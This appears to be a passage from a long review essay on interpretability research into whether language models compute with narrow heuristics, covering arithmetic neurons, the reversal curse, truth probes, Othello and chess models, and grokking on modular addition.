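*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested three Llama models on the same 2,520 multiplications written in ordinary symbols, as Python code and as word problems. Llama-3-8B got 75% right in symbols, 97% in code and 65% in word problems. Answer length can't explain the difference, because every answer is a single token in all three formats. The table shows the percentage each model got right.

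| Model | Symbols | Python code | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21.0 | 73.3 | 48.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.0 | 90.3 | 49.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.4 | 96.9 | 65.3 |

Llama-3-8B solved 2,442 of the problems when they were written in code and 1,899 when they were written in symbols, so it solved at least 543 in code that it got wrong in symbols. The model can evidently compute these products. It may have separate rules for code, or one set of rules that works less well for symbols.

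### The same neurons in three formats

Naganna and colleagues repeated the search for heuristic neurons that Nikankin and colleagues had done on bare sums. For each format, they patched the neurons in the later MLPs one at a time to rank them by importance, then compared the rankings. For addition in Llama-3-8B, the three formats shared 784 neurons, or about 49 in each of 16 layers. Three unrelated lists of 200 neurons per layer would share almost none. The overlap was greatest among the 50 to 100 most important neurons in each layer, and lower-ranked neurons were more specific to one format.

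Two ablation experiments tested whether the model relies on the shared neurons for arithmetic. In the keep-only test, the researchers kept the shared neurons in the later MLPs and replaced the activity of each remaining neuron with its average. Keeping 100 to 500 neurons per layer brought faithfulness close to the full model's for addition and subtraction, while multiplication and division recovered more gradually. In the knockout test, they replaced only the shared neurons' activity with its average. Faithfulness dropped quickly, whereas removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

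Both tests are good evidence that the three formats share the last stage of the computation. Because the tests left the attention heads and the earlier layers intact, they don't show that the formats also share the stage before it, in which the model has to extract two numbers and an operation from a story about apples.

### Repairing a failed run

Naganna and colleagues then took problems that a model solved in one format and failed in another, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed run, at the last position only. With about 50 neurons per layer, this repaired more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85% of those in multiplication. Copying the activity of the same number of randomly chosen neurons repaired almost none.

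Results for division were less consistent. Activity from word problems repaired about 90% of the failures, but activity from code repaired a smaller share, and its success rate fell as the researchers copied activity from more neurons. They suspect that the larger sets include neurons that behave differently in code and interfere with the answer.

They conclude that the model uses the same heuristics in every format, and that most failures come from how strongly those heuristics respond. Suppose a model solves 226 − 68 when it's written in code but gets it wrong when it's written in symbols. On this account, the model uses the same neuron to favour answers between 150 and 180 in both formats, but in the failed run that neuron and its neighbours respond too weakly, or the wrong neurons respond.

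The high repair rate is weaker evidence for this than it looks. In the successful run, the shared neurons raise the logit of 158. If we copy their activity into another run, they will raise the logit of 158 there too, whatever that run was doing. The repair would work even if the failed run had relied on different neurons, as long as the copied signal was strong enough to outweigh them. Activity from a run on a different problem would be a useful comparison, since it should raise the logit of that problem's answer instead. Naganna and colleagues describe such a control but don't discuss its result.

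The keep-only and knockout tests are better evidence than the transfer that the rules are shared, because in those tests the neurons respond to each prompt in its own format. The transfer helps to roughly locate the fault. If the right activity in these neurons is enough to produce the right answer, the layers after them must be working, and the fault must lie in the neurons' inputs. Those inputs come from earlier layers and from the attention heads that carry the operands to the last position. Naganna and colleagues cite earlier work in which a small set of attention connections carried the operands for simple prompts but was not enough for word problems or code.

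The main results also cover only repairs of symbolic problems, made using the model's activity on code or word problems. The failures that matter most to users are probably the reverse, where a model can compute 226 − 68 in symbols but gets it wrong in a word problem. We don't know how many of those failures the same method would repair.

### Do the shared neurons keep their roles?

A neuron could matter in all three formats and still follow a different rule in each. Naganna and colleagues therefore labeled the shared neurons separately for each format, using the rule types that Nikankin and colleagues had defined, such as ranges and remainders. On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons in Llama-3-8B received exactly the same labels in all three formats. The share was 54% for addition and between 20% and 25% for the other operations.

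This standard is strict because a neuron can have several labels, and a single extra label in one format counts as a mismatch. For example, a neuron fails the test if it has the labels "digit pattern in the answer" and "remainder of the answer" in symbols, and both of these plus "range of an operand" in word problems, even though it has kept most of its role. Across pairs of formats, a neuron's labels overlapped by 75% on average. Randomly shuffling the labels produced exact matches for about 5% of the neurons in addition and 1 to 2% in the other operations, so the agreement is far better than chance.

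The labels that concern the answer seem to change least between formats. For addition, there were 808 labels for digit patterns in the answer in symbols, 800 in code and 758 in word problems. Labels for ranges of a single operand fell from 167 in symbols to 96 in code. This would make sense if the formats differ mainly in how they present the operands, and the model processes them similarly once it has something close to an answer. However, 190 of the 784 shared neurons for addition matched no rule, so the labels describe only part of the shared mechanism.

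These results come from base models with at most 8 billion parameters and no training to follow instructions. The researchers found the neurons using problems that the models solved, all with answers below 1,000, and each format followed a controlled pattern. Real word problems contain irrelevant numbers and unusual phrasing, so the same neurons may not receive the right operands there.

### The same number in text and in a picture

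If the formats share only their last stage, that may simply be because the model has to write the same number in every format, so the late layers have to prepare the same token. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *Beyond the Readout* with a larger change of format. They gave Gemma4-12B, a Google model that reads text and images, additions and subtractions of numbers below 100, either as text or as a picture of the same expression.

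The model's internal vector at each position has 3,840 dimensions. Juan and colleagues searched this space for 22 directions that control the answer, meaning that swapping the values along them between two runs also swaps the answers. They searched separately for text and for images. If both formats stored the number along the same directions, the directions found for text would work just as well on images.

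For the same operation, a set of changes borrowed from the other format achieved only 53% of the effect of the format's own set. Rotating the borrowed changes and rescaling them all by the same factor raised this to 91%, while rescaling alone achieved less than 1%. The numbers therefore keep the same arrangement relative to one another in both formats, although the arrangement is about a third smaller in images.

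To check whether this shared arrangement was only preparation for the next digit, the researchers split the 22 directions into nine that the output layer uses to choose a digit and 13 that it cannot use. These 13 still carried the number. When two numbers had the same first digit, swapping their values along the 13 directions left that digit unchanged but changed the next one to the expected digit in 78% of cases. So at least in this model, the formats share more than the final step of writing a digit, although the study covers only sums the model got right in both formats.

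The rotation matters for a set of heuristics because a heuristic that reads numbers along the text directions would get a distorted value from a picture. A model can therefore appear to have one concept of number and still need an intermediate step to make the heuristics for one format work in another.

### Facts as sums of partial cues

Models also seem to recall facts by adding up narrow rules. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", mostly in Pythia-2.8B. They measured how much each component contributed directly to the logits of possible answers, and traced each contribution to words in the prompt.

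Some attention heads read the subject, the Colosseum, and promote things connected with it, such as Italy and Rome. Others read the relation, "is in the country of", and promote countries in general, such as Italy and Spain. A third group reads both and promotes both kinds of answer. The MLPs at the last position also promote countries. Italy scores highest because it gets support from both the subject and the relation, while Rome gets support only from the subject and Spain only from the relation.

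Partial cues can add up to an exact rule. Chughtai and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to the score for "yes" if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and "no" has a fixed score of 1.5. For 12, "yes" scores 2, so the answer is "yes". For 4, "yes" scores only 1, so the answer is "no". Neither circuit tests for divisibility by 6, but their combined score gives the right answer for every whole number.

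The heads that attend to the subject respond in much the same way whatever the question is. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still promotes "basketball". These heads should therefore still work when a question is reworded. If someone asks which nation the Colosseum stands in, they attend to the same name and should promote "Italy" as before. Only the heads that attend to the relation have to handle unfamiliar words, and they only have to detect that the question is about countries.

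The mechanism should do much worse if the question leaves out the subject. Suppose a model has learned from the sentence "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" and is then asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. Hawthorne's name is now the answer and isn't in the prompt, so the heads that start from his name lack the input they need. Chughtai and colleagues call this a partial explanation of a failure that other researchers had already found, and they describe their evidence for it as indirect. They also used a small set of facts they had written by hand, and preliminary results suggested that the heads are less cleanly separated in larger models.

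### Facts in reverse

This failure is known as the reversal curse. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts about invented people, so that the facts could not have appeared in its earlier training data. The name came before the description in one set of facts and after it in another. Each set had 30 facts, and each fact had 30 paraphrases that kept the same order of name and description. The researchers then asked about the facts with prompts that were not in the training data.

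When the description came first in both training and the question, the model gave the right name 96.7% of the time. When the name came first in both, it gave the right description 50% of the time, partly because a description is harder to match word for word. When the question reversed the training order, accuracy was 0.1% or less, and the correct name was no more probable than a random name from the training data.

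Berglund and colleagues tested rewording and reversal together. The model did well on new prompts that kept the order of the training sentences, but failed when the order was reversed, despite the paraphrases in its training data. It still failed when they added other facts in both orders so that it could learn the general pattern. Models could easily reverse a fact given in the prompt, so they can do the logic but can't retrieve a stored fact when prompted with the part that came second in training.

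GPT-4 showed a similar gap on questions about real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when researchers gave it those parents' names and asked for their famous child, it succeeded only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on. Most text about Mary Lee Pfeiffer, for example, presumably mentions her because she is Tom Cruise's mother, and sentences that begin with her name must be rare.

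A reversal test also has to ask a question that the original fact answers. According to *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026), exchanging A and B in "A is B" doesn't always produce such a question. "Fido is a dog" doesn't imply that a dog is Fido, and a model that answered "Fido" when asked to name a dog would have overgeneralized. The invented facts avoid this problem because each description is meant to fit only one person.

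### What varied wording in training changes

The success with new prompts may have depended on the 30 paraphrases. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this by controlling everything a model read. They invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, with a birth date, birthplace, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. They trained small models from scratch on these biographies and then fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people. They then tested whether the models could answer the same questions about the other half, whose biographies the models had also read.

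Models trained on one biography per person, with the sentences always in the same order, could reproduce the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 96.6% when each person had five biographies in different words and with the sentences shuffled. Both kinds of variety helped on their own, since different wordings in a fixed order gave 41% and five shuffled copies of the same sentences gave 70%.

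The researchers used linear probes to try to read a person's employer from the model's internal state at several points in the biography. With one biography per person, the probes were right about 2% of the time or less until the words just before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. With five shuffled biographies per person, the probes could identify the employer almost perfectly right after the person's name.

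The first model had apparently learned a rule like "born on October 2, 1996, in Princeton, studied communications at MIT, so works at Meta". This rule is always correct on the training text, because those details always come before the employer and together identify one person. It doesn't apply to a question that contains only the name. Shuffling the details breaks the rule, because the employer may then come before the others, and only the name always precedes it. The results for birth dates support this explanation. The birth date always came straight after the name, and even with one biography per person the model got 33% of birth dates right, far more than for other details.

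This is a clear example of two rules that fit the same training text equally well but give different answers to a new question. The training text determined which rule the model learned. When it learned the wrong one, larger models, longer training and different ways of fine-tuning didn't help. But when the researchers mixed questions about half of the people into the training from the start, a single biography per person was enough for 86.6% accuracy on questions about the other half. Varied biographies for some people also improved the answers about people who had only one.

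That last result is encouraging for large models, whose training data describes well-known people in many different wordings. But obscure facts may appear in one wording on one web page, which puts them in much the same position as the single biographies. The models in these experiments were small and trained on little besides biographies, so the exact percentages are unlikely to carry over to large models.

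Varied wording in the training text doesn't help models recall facts in reverse. In a companion paper, also titled *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li asked models to name the person with a given birth date and other details. Accuracy stayed close to zero unless the training text also gave the details before the name.

The same paper found that models can also fail on questions whose answer is one small step away from a stored fact. A model that could give everyone's month of birth couldn't learn to say whether the month was even or odd after training on 25,000 examples. It succeeded if it first wrote down the month. A model can therefore fail even when the question keeps the person's name, if it has no direct rule from the name to the answer.

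### How far newer models still show these effects

Leading models of late 2025 handle ordinary rewording well. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to where the fact appears and checked whether it could supply the missing piece. They then asked about the fact in both directions without that text, using wording close to the article and a more natural rephrasing.

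The rephrasing made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons. This is good evidence that wording has little effect on a model's overall score, but weaker evidence about single facts, because the comparisons were between whole distributions of scores. If a rephrasing made a model lose 50 facts and gain 50 others, its score would stay the same.

Direction still mattered, but much less than in the experiments with invented facts. GPT-5 answered 82.9% of questions in the article's order and 74% of reversed ones, among facts it had stored. With its written reasoning on, the gap shrank from about nine points to two.

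This doesn't show that newer models have overcome the reversal curse, because Calderon and colleagues defined a fact's direction by the order in one Wikipedia article. A model may have read the same fact in the other order elsewhere, which can't happen with an invented fact that appears in only one order. Their results for rare facts fit this explanation. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited, but it could directly recall only 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones.

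They draw a different conclusion from a multiple-choice version of the test, in which reversed questions were no harder than direct ones. They think this shows that the models have learned the association in both directions and only have trouble recalling it. But a model with only a one-way rule could also do well, because the options supply the name that a reversed question leaves out. If the question asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and the options include Oasis, the model can start from "Oasis" and retrieve the club.

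Written reasoning could help in the same way if the model lists a few bands from Manchester and checks each one. Calderon and colleagues think reasoning mainly helps models recall stored facts, because it recovered 40 to 65% of the stored facts that the leading models had failed to recall, but far fewer of the facts they hadn't stored. Listing and checking candidates would also produce this pattern, because the check depends on a stored fact.

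Attempts to fix the reversal curse mostly change the training data. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on every text twice, once in the normal order and once backwards with names left intact, and reported far better results on reversed questions. They argue that more text alone won't solve the problem, because most facts are too rare. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed the training data in a different way and raised a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy on reversals from almost zero to 50%. They take this as a sign that the failure isn't inherent to autoregressive models.

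Models trained to fill in missing words do better on reversal tests, but they may still not have learned one fact that works in both directions. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared such models and found that they succeeded only if their training had made them predict the name that the reversed question asks for. The models' internal states fitted two separate entries, one for each direction, better than a single entry for both. If so, the training adds a second narrow rule and leaves the first unchanged.

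### Does an internal signal of truth survive rewording?

Researchers can often tell from a model's internal activity whether a statement it has just read is true. If this signal reflects what the model has stored about the world, it should stay the same when the statement's form changes but its meaning doesn't. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested this in ten models by adding typos and stray punctuation, reordering words to resemble Yoda's speech in *Star Wars*, and translating the statements into French and Spanish.

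One study measured how well a probe separates true statements from false ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On simple, unaltered statements, Llama 3.1 8B scored at least 0.96 with each of three methods. The scores fell as the text became less like ordinary English. The researchers trained new probes on the altered statements, so the decline wasn't only caused by testing probes on unfamiliar text. The separation between true and false also weakened for questions that the model could normally answer correctly.

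Larger models were not clearly better. On the researchers' main internal measure, the signal declined fastest in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, although a measure based on the models' true-or-false answers improved slightly with size.

Haller and colleagues conclude that models store knowledge in a shallow form tied to familiar wording, but their results support a narrower claim. A typo can damage the name the model needs to find a fact, so heavy typos may remove information as well as change the surface form. The translations came from another model and may contain mistakes. Negated statements, which are ordinary English, had no effect on one of the probes. The researchers did not test natural paraphrases because they had trouble generating many that were both unusual and faithful.

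This makes the results compatible with those of Calderon and colleagues. Current models answer about equally well when a question is reworded in a normal way, while the internal signal fades when the text becomes strange. We would need internal measurements on natural paraphrases to know whether the signal of truth is as stable as the answers. We would also need to test whether such signals can predict a model's mistakes on rephrased questions, since a weak signal doesn't always come with a wrong answer.

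### Which rewordings keep the parts within reach?

In arithmetic and recall, rewording does little harm if the new wording keeps the inputs that the rules use. A word problem about 226 apples contains the same two numbers as the bare subtraction, and once those numbers reach the last position, largely the same neurons can process them. A rephrased question about the Colosseum still contains its name. The letter sums that Yan and colleagues used contained none of the inputs that the rules for ordinary numbers use.

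The rules also have to work in the direction the question asks. Arithmetic seems to have an advantage over facts here, because models have no special trouble when asked what must be added to 68 to get 226. That question is the subtraction 226 − 68, and training text is full of subtractions, whereas a fact about an obscure composer may appear in only one direction. Many of the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found serve only one operation, which suggests that the model learned subtraction largely from examples of subtraction rather than by reversing addition.

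We can predict many reversal failures from this without looking inside a model, as long as we know the order in which its training text presents each fact. That order is easy to know for invented facts but usually impossible to know for a commercial model trained on unpublished text. In that case, an internal test for a route from the description to the name could give us information we can't get from the training data.

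## When do collections of narrow rules generalize well?

An ensemble of narrow rules can solve problems that are not in the training data, because many different problems train each rule. For example, a training set containing a random 1% of the million subtractions with operands from 0 to 999 still includes about 100 examples of each pair of last digits.

The table gives the same count for other rules, with 226 − 68 as the example.

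| What the rule responds to | Share of all problems | Expected examples among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Last digits 6 and 8 | 1% | 100 |
| Remainders 1 and 2 on division by 3 | 11.1% | 1,109 |
| Answer between 150 and 180 | 2.6% | 259 |
| The exact problem 226 − 68 | 0.0001% | 0.01 |
| Answer between 1,150 and 1,180 | 0% | 0 |

Withholding more problems does little harm. With only 1,000 training problems, each pair of last digits still has about 10 examples, and the chance that at least one of the 100 pairs is missing is below 1%. A large share of the pairs, around 37, is missing only when the training set shrinks to about 100 problems.

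Even training on all million subtraction problems with numbers below 1,000 would leave the rule for answers between 1,150 and 1,180 untrained, because no two of these numbers differ by that much.

Generalization therefore depends more on which problems we withhold from training than on how many. If we remove every problem with last digits 6 and 8, the model still trains on 99% of the problems but has no examples from which to learn the rule for those digits. It could easily do worse on the withheld 1% than a model trained on a random 1% does on the other 99%.

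We need to distinguish new combinations of learned parts from parts the model never learned. An input is a new combination if training often included each feature the rules respond to, but never all of them together. It contains a new part if it needs a rule that had no training examples. Longer numbers contain new parts, because their sizes and some of their digit positions are new, which fits the collapse in performance on them.

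This count is optimistic, because a rule about last digits only works if the model can identify the last digit. Llama3-8B represents 226 as a single token, and the token itself doesn't indicate that the number ends in 6. In a training set of 1,000 subtractions, about 135 of the 1,000 possible numbers would not appear in either position, so a model trained on nothing else couldn't learn their last digits. A language model can learn them from other text, but then its success on new arithmetic problems depends on that text as well as on the problems it has seen.

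### Legal moves in Othello

The best-studied ensemble outside arithmetic plays Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A player may move to an empty square only if one or more of the opponent's discs fill a straight or diagonal line between that square and one of the player's own discs. The discs in between then change colour.

OthelloGPT is a transformer with eight layers and 25 million parameters. It was trained on lists of random legal Othello moves, such as "C3, C4, D5", and was never shown the board. Its top prediction is illegal about 0.01% of the time. Linear probes can read the contents of each square from the model's internal activity, and when researchers edit that activity to represent a different board, the model predicts moves that are legal on that board. These results suggested that the model might have learned a compact procedure for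 updating a board.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong by the user jylin04 and colleagues, argues otherwise. It describes a neuron in an early layer that responds when a player has just moved to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied. The neuron pushes the model's internal record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "belongs to the player who just moved". It does not apply the same rule elsewhere on the board, so different neurons have to handle a similar line one row down.

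This rule is wrong in some positions. The neuron checks whether B4 and C4 are occupied but not who owns the discs, so it also responds when there is nothing to capture. In those cases the model gets the squares right only in later layers. Its internal record of a square often flips back and forth across the early layers, as we would expect if the model were adding up many unreliable rules.

The rules in the later layers are much cleaner. A move is legal if at least one line pattern is present, such as two opposing discs followed by one of the player's own. There are 1,036 such patterns across the board's rows, columns and diagonals. The researchers found 610 neurons that detect groups of these patterns almost perfectly, with an F1 score (a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms) above 0.99. In three of the later layers, such neurons covered 75% of the patterns. Coverage was 91%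 with a threshold of 0.9 and fewer restrictions on which neurons counted.

This match is much closer than the 60% overlap that Nikankin and colleagues required in arithmetic, but the causal evidence is weaker. Switching off a pattern neuron in the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5% on average. Switching one off in the last layer raised the probability by 15%, so those neurons suppress moves. The researchers planned to rebuild the model by hand from its rules, which would be a stronger test. They also couldn't rule out that a compact algorithm exists alongside the rules.

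If their account is right, the model succeeds in new games because these games combine line patterns that also occur in other games. Almost every full game is new after a few dozen random moves. Long patterns must be rarer than short ones. jylin04 and colleagues suggest that the remaining errors may come from rare cases that the rules handle badly, but they had not yet examined the errors.

### Is arithmetic different?

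Nikankin and colleagues accept that heuristics can be enough to predict legal moves reliably in a board game. They think arithmetic is different because no heuristic is likely to work for all possible results.

This is right for longer numbers, because numbers have no largest size and so no list of size ranges can be complete. The list of 1,036 Othello patterns is complete because the board always has 64 squares.

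The argument is much weaker between 0 and 1,000, the range tested in the experiments, because a finite set of rules about last digits, remainders and ranges could cover every answer. No single rule covers every arithmetic problem or every Othello board, so the limits of individual heuristics can't explain the difference between the two tasks.

A better reason is that the tasks combine their rules differently. In Othello, one pattern is enough to make a move legal, whatever the rest of the board looks like. A position also usually has several legal moves, and the model passes the test if it picks any of them. A model that misses one pattern can therefore still make a legal move. In arithmetic, several rules together have to pick out one answer from about a thousand, and a weak signal from one of them can lead the model to output a neighbouring number. Small gaps in the rules therefore do much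 more harm in arithmetic, even when every part of the problem is familiar.

### Good predictions from a bad map

A high rate of legal moves can also be poor evidence that a model tracks the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that ignores the board and always picks a column at random will make a legal move in over 99% of positions.

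They therefore tested whether models treat two ways of reaching the same situation alike. Their main example was the New York driving directions that broke down when streets closed. They trained models on three kinds of route, then forced random detours by replacing some of a model's turns with other legal turns. The table shows the percentage of trips that still reached their destination by valid streets.

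| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest routes with varied traffic | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

The model trained on random walks didn't have a coherent map either. The map reconstructed from its directions included streets with impossible orientations. When two routes led to the same place and had the same destination, the model allowed the same continuations only half the time. Yet it coped even when half of its turns were detours, so an incoherent map doesn't always make a model brittle.

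The coverage of the training data explains the difference better. A model trained on shortest routes gets no examples of a car that has just taken a wrong turn, whereas random walks contain many. The random-walk model also trained on 91 million routes, compared with 2.9 million and 31 million for the others, so the amount of data may account for some of its advantage.

Two Othello models gave a similar result. The one trained on championship games failed as soon as the researchers introduced detours. The one trained on random games, as OthelloGPT was, played almost perfectly even with detours. Random detours are ordinary moves in random games. The experiment therefore shows that varied training can bring more situations into the training distribution, which is useful, but not that a bag of heuristics can be robust outside it.

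### Unfamiliar positions in chess

Chess provides a better test because researchers can remove whole types of position from the training data. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter transformer on about 525 million positions to predict the best move according to Stockfish, a strong chess engine. They left out positions that only arise after a pawn promotes to another piece, such as boards with three white queens. The table shows how often the model chose a legal move and how often its move matched Stockfish's.

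| Positions | Legal (%) | Same as Stockfish (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100 | 56.3 |
| Too many pieces of one kind | 97.2 | 30.5 |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 97.6 | 30.6 |
| Shuffled starting pieces (Chess960) | 96.45 | 22.7 |
| Up to 4 rooks and 15 knights | 90.2 | 2.0 |

A third queen moves just like the first, so the model can find its legal moves with parts it already has. But the quality of a move depends on the whole position, and a board with fifteen knights has little in common with anything in training. The 2% score on the knight positions is a clear failure, even though the scores in the last column aren't fully comparable. An opening position has many good moves, and Stockfish's choice is only one of them.

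The model's illegal moves also fit this explanation. On 1,000 puzzles with the excluded kinds of position, it made four, all with a pinned piece, which has to stay put because it shields its own king. Whether a piece is pinned depends on how three pieces line up, not on how any one of them moves. Still, 342 of the puzzles contained a pinned piece, so the model nearly always handled pins correctly.

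Mészáros and colleagues did not look for narrow rules inside the model, so their result is evidence that transformers can recombine learned parts, but not that heuristic ensembles can. A legality score of 97% would also be poor over a whole game, because if errors were independent, a model would get through 40 moves without an illegal one only 30% of the time.

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 smaller chess models on lists of moves. The best ones made legal moves on 99.75 to 99.98% of test positions. They then tested each model in whole games against programs that chose among the legal moves in different ways. The strongest program looked for the move most likely to provoke an illegal reply.

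One model learned to predict the next move from 16 million human games. Against an opponent that moved at random, it made an illegal move in 11% of games that began with an opening from its training data, and in 50% of games that began with 60 random moves. Against the strongest opponent, the rates were about 39% and 86%. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the model looks sound only because its own good moves keep the game in positions similar to those in its training data.

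That seems right, but the rise is smaller per move. If the model makes another 60 moves in each game and its errors are independent, going from 11% to 50% means its error rate per move rises from about 0.2% to 1.1%. The rules still mostly work in strange positions, but a determined opponent can find positions where they fail.

Random training data didn't help here as it did with the taxi routes. A model trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 67% of games against a random opponent. This may be because both sides then play at random, which makes the games longer and stranger.

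Many of the models also became very unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the maximum in training. Balogh and Jelasity infer that the models lack a length-independent representation of the board. But the models use GPT-2's design, in which position encodings beyond the longest training text are untrained, so a model could fail in longer games even if its chess rules were perfect.

The model in the 2025 experiments receives the current board, whereas these models have to work it out from a list of moves, which may be the harder part of the task. OthelloGPT seems to use its messiest rules to work out the board and its cleanest ones to find legal moves on it. A commenter on the Othello post points out that the obvious method of updating the board takes up to 60 steps in sequence, but the model has only eight layers. Rough rules that run in parallel may be close to the best it can do. The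 chess experiments also differ in model size and training data, so they can't settle whether working out the board is the harder part.

A model that works out the board can also still fail if it doesn't use the result. Balogh and Jelasity trained probes to read the board from each model's activity, and had an opponent choose moves that would mislead the probe. When the model trained on human games then made an illegal move, about four times in five the move was also illegal on the board the probe read.

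### The same rules on a new task

Even if a model handles new games well, its rules may be of little use for a different task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the force of gravity on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

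F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted them, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's law. Three of the five formulas didn't include distance at all. The same search found the correct law every time for a model that had received the true masses, positions and velocities.

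They conclude that the transformer relies on piecemeal heuristics. The poor predictions are good evidence that it hadn't learned to use Newton's law. The five formulas are weaker evidence that it applies five separate laws, since a formula search will also return an odd formula if the predictions follow no simple law.

They tested Othello models in a similar way. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained a model further on a small sample, and checked whether it gave the same label to different lists of moves that lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer that had first learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.70, and so did one with no Othello training. When they trained models to output the board, the predicted boards often contained mistakes but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones, so the models had learned enough about the board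 to find legal moves but not necessarily more.

This kind of failure appears when the task changes, so it isn't brittleness in the sense used here. If a model only has to predict legal moves, confusing two boards that allow the same moves doesn't make its predictions less accurate. But the failure is a reason to doubt that a model trained on predictions has learned the underlying science.

### The Heuristics Hypothesis

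Some people think that all neural network computation works like this. *The Heuristics Hypothesis*, a LessWrong post from 2024, defines a heuristic as a "local, interpretable, and simple function" learned from training data. Each layer contains many heuristics, and later layers use their outputs. The post claims that a network generalizes when it can combine learned heuristics in ways that were not in its training data.

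This contradicts the usual inference that a model relying on heuristics will be brittle. In the comments, the author agrees with a reader that people too often take "heuristic" to mean something that doesn't generalize at all.

The main objection in the comments, raised by one reader, is that the hypothesis makes no predictions. The author concedes that any computation can be described as a combination of simple functions if we allow enough of them, but replies that the hypothesis also includes the claim that people will be able to understand the pieces, which experiments could refute. The reader points out that understanding the pieces doesn't guarantee understanding the whole, since a person can understand each logic gate in a computer without understanding what billions of them do together. Another reader suggests adding limits, for example that each heuristic depends on fewer than five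 others in the layers below. The author wants to see more experiments before committing to any limits.

A second dispute concerns shift ciphers, which replace every letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. GPT-4 is unusually good at decoding shifts of 13, the most common kind in online text, but it also does better on small shifts than on large ones. One commenter sees the advantage on small shifts as a sign of real, if noisy, reasoning, because a collection of memorized rules should work better on common shifts than on simple ones. The author replies that the model may have a heuristic that moves a letter by one place, which it can apply only a limited number of times.

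Both explanations predict the same scores. If each one-place step works 97% of the time, three steps succeed 91% of the time and twelve steps 69%. The author's version would need only 26 narrow rules, one per letter, to decode every possible shift, provided the model can chain them. In that case, the model generalizes by chaining the rules, and we couldn't determine from a list of them how far it generalizes.

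A commenter on the Othello post notes that a fast circuit for adding numbers consists of many simple local operations that run at the same time, so someone who examined them one by one might see only a bag of heuristics. To decide whether such a collection counts as an algorithm, the commenter suggests asking whether a short program could generate the whole list of operations for a problem of any size. Othello's line patterns meet this criterion, because a few lines of code can list all 1,036 of them, as well as the patterns for a board of any other size. However, OthelloGPT seems to have learned its rules separately for each part of the board, so it would have no neurons for the extra patterns if we added a ninth row.

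## Do models with a general algorithm hold up better?

To infer brittleness from heuristics, we must assume that networks with a general algorithm are less brittle. If both kinds of network fail on the same unfamiliar inputs, we learn little about how a model will generalize by finding heuristics inside it. The best evidence comes from small transformers trained on a single task, because researchers have worked out their mechanisms in far more detail than those of any large language model.

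### Addition that wraps around

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

The model soon got the training pairs right but did badly on the withheld pairs. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the withheld pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this kind of late jump grokking.

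The final network places each number on five circles, like the dials in the Clock account of larger models. Each circle has its own frequency k, and the five values are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The network combines the positions of a and b, and the score of each candidate answer c is roughly

score(c) = the sum over the five values of k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

For the right answer, a + b − c is 0 or 113, so all five cosines equal 1 and the total is 5. The waves partly cancel for a wrong answer. If all five have equal weight, the highest-scoring wrong answer is 16 places from the right one and scores about 2.6.

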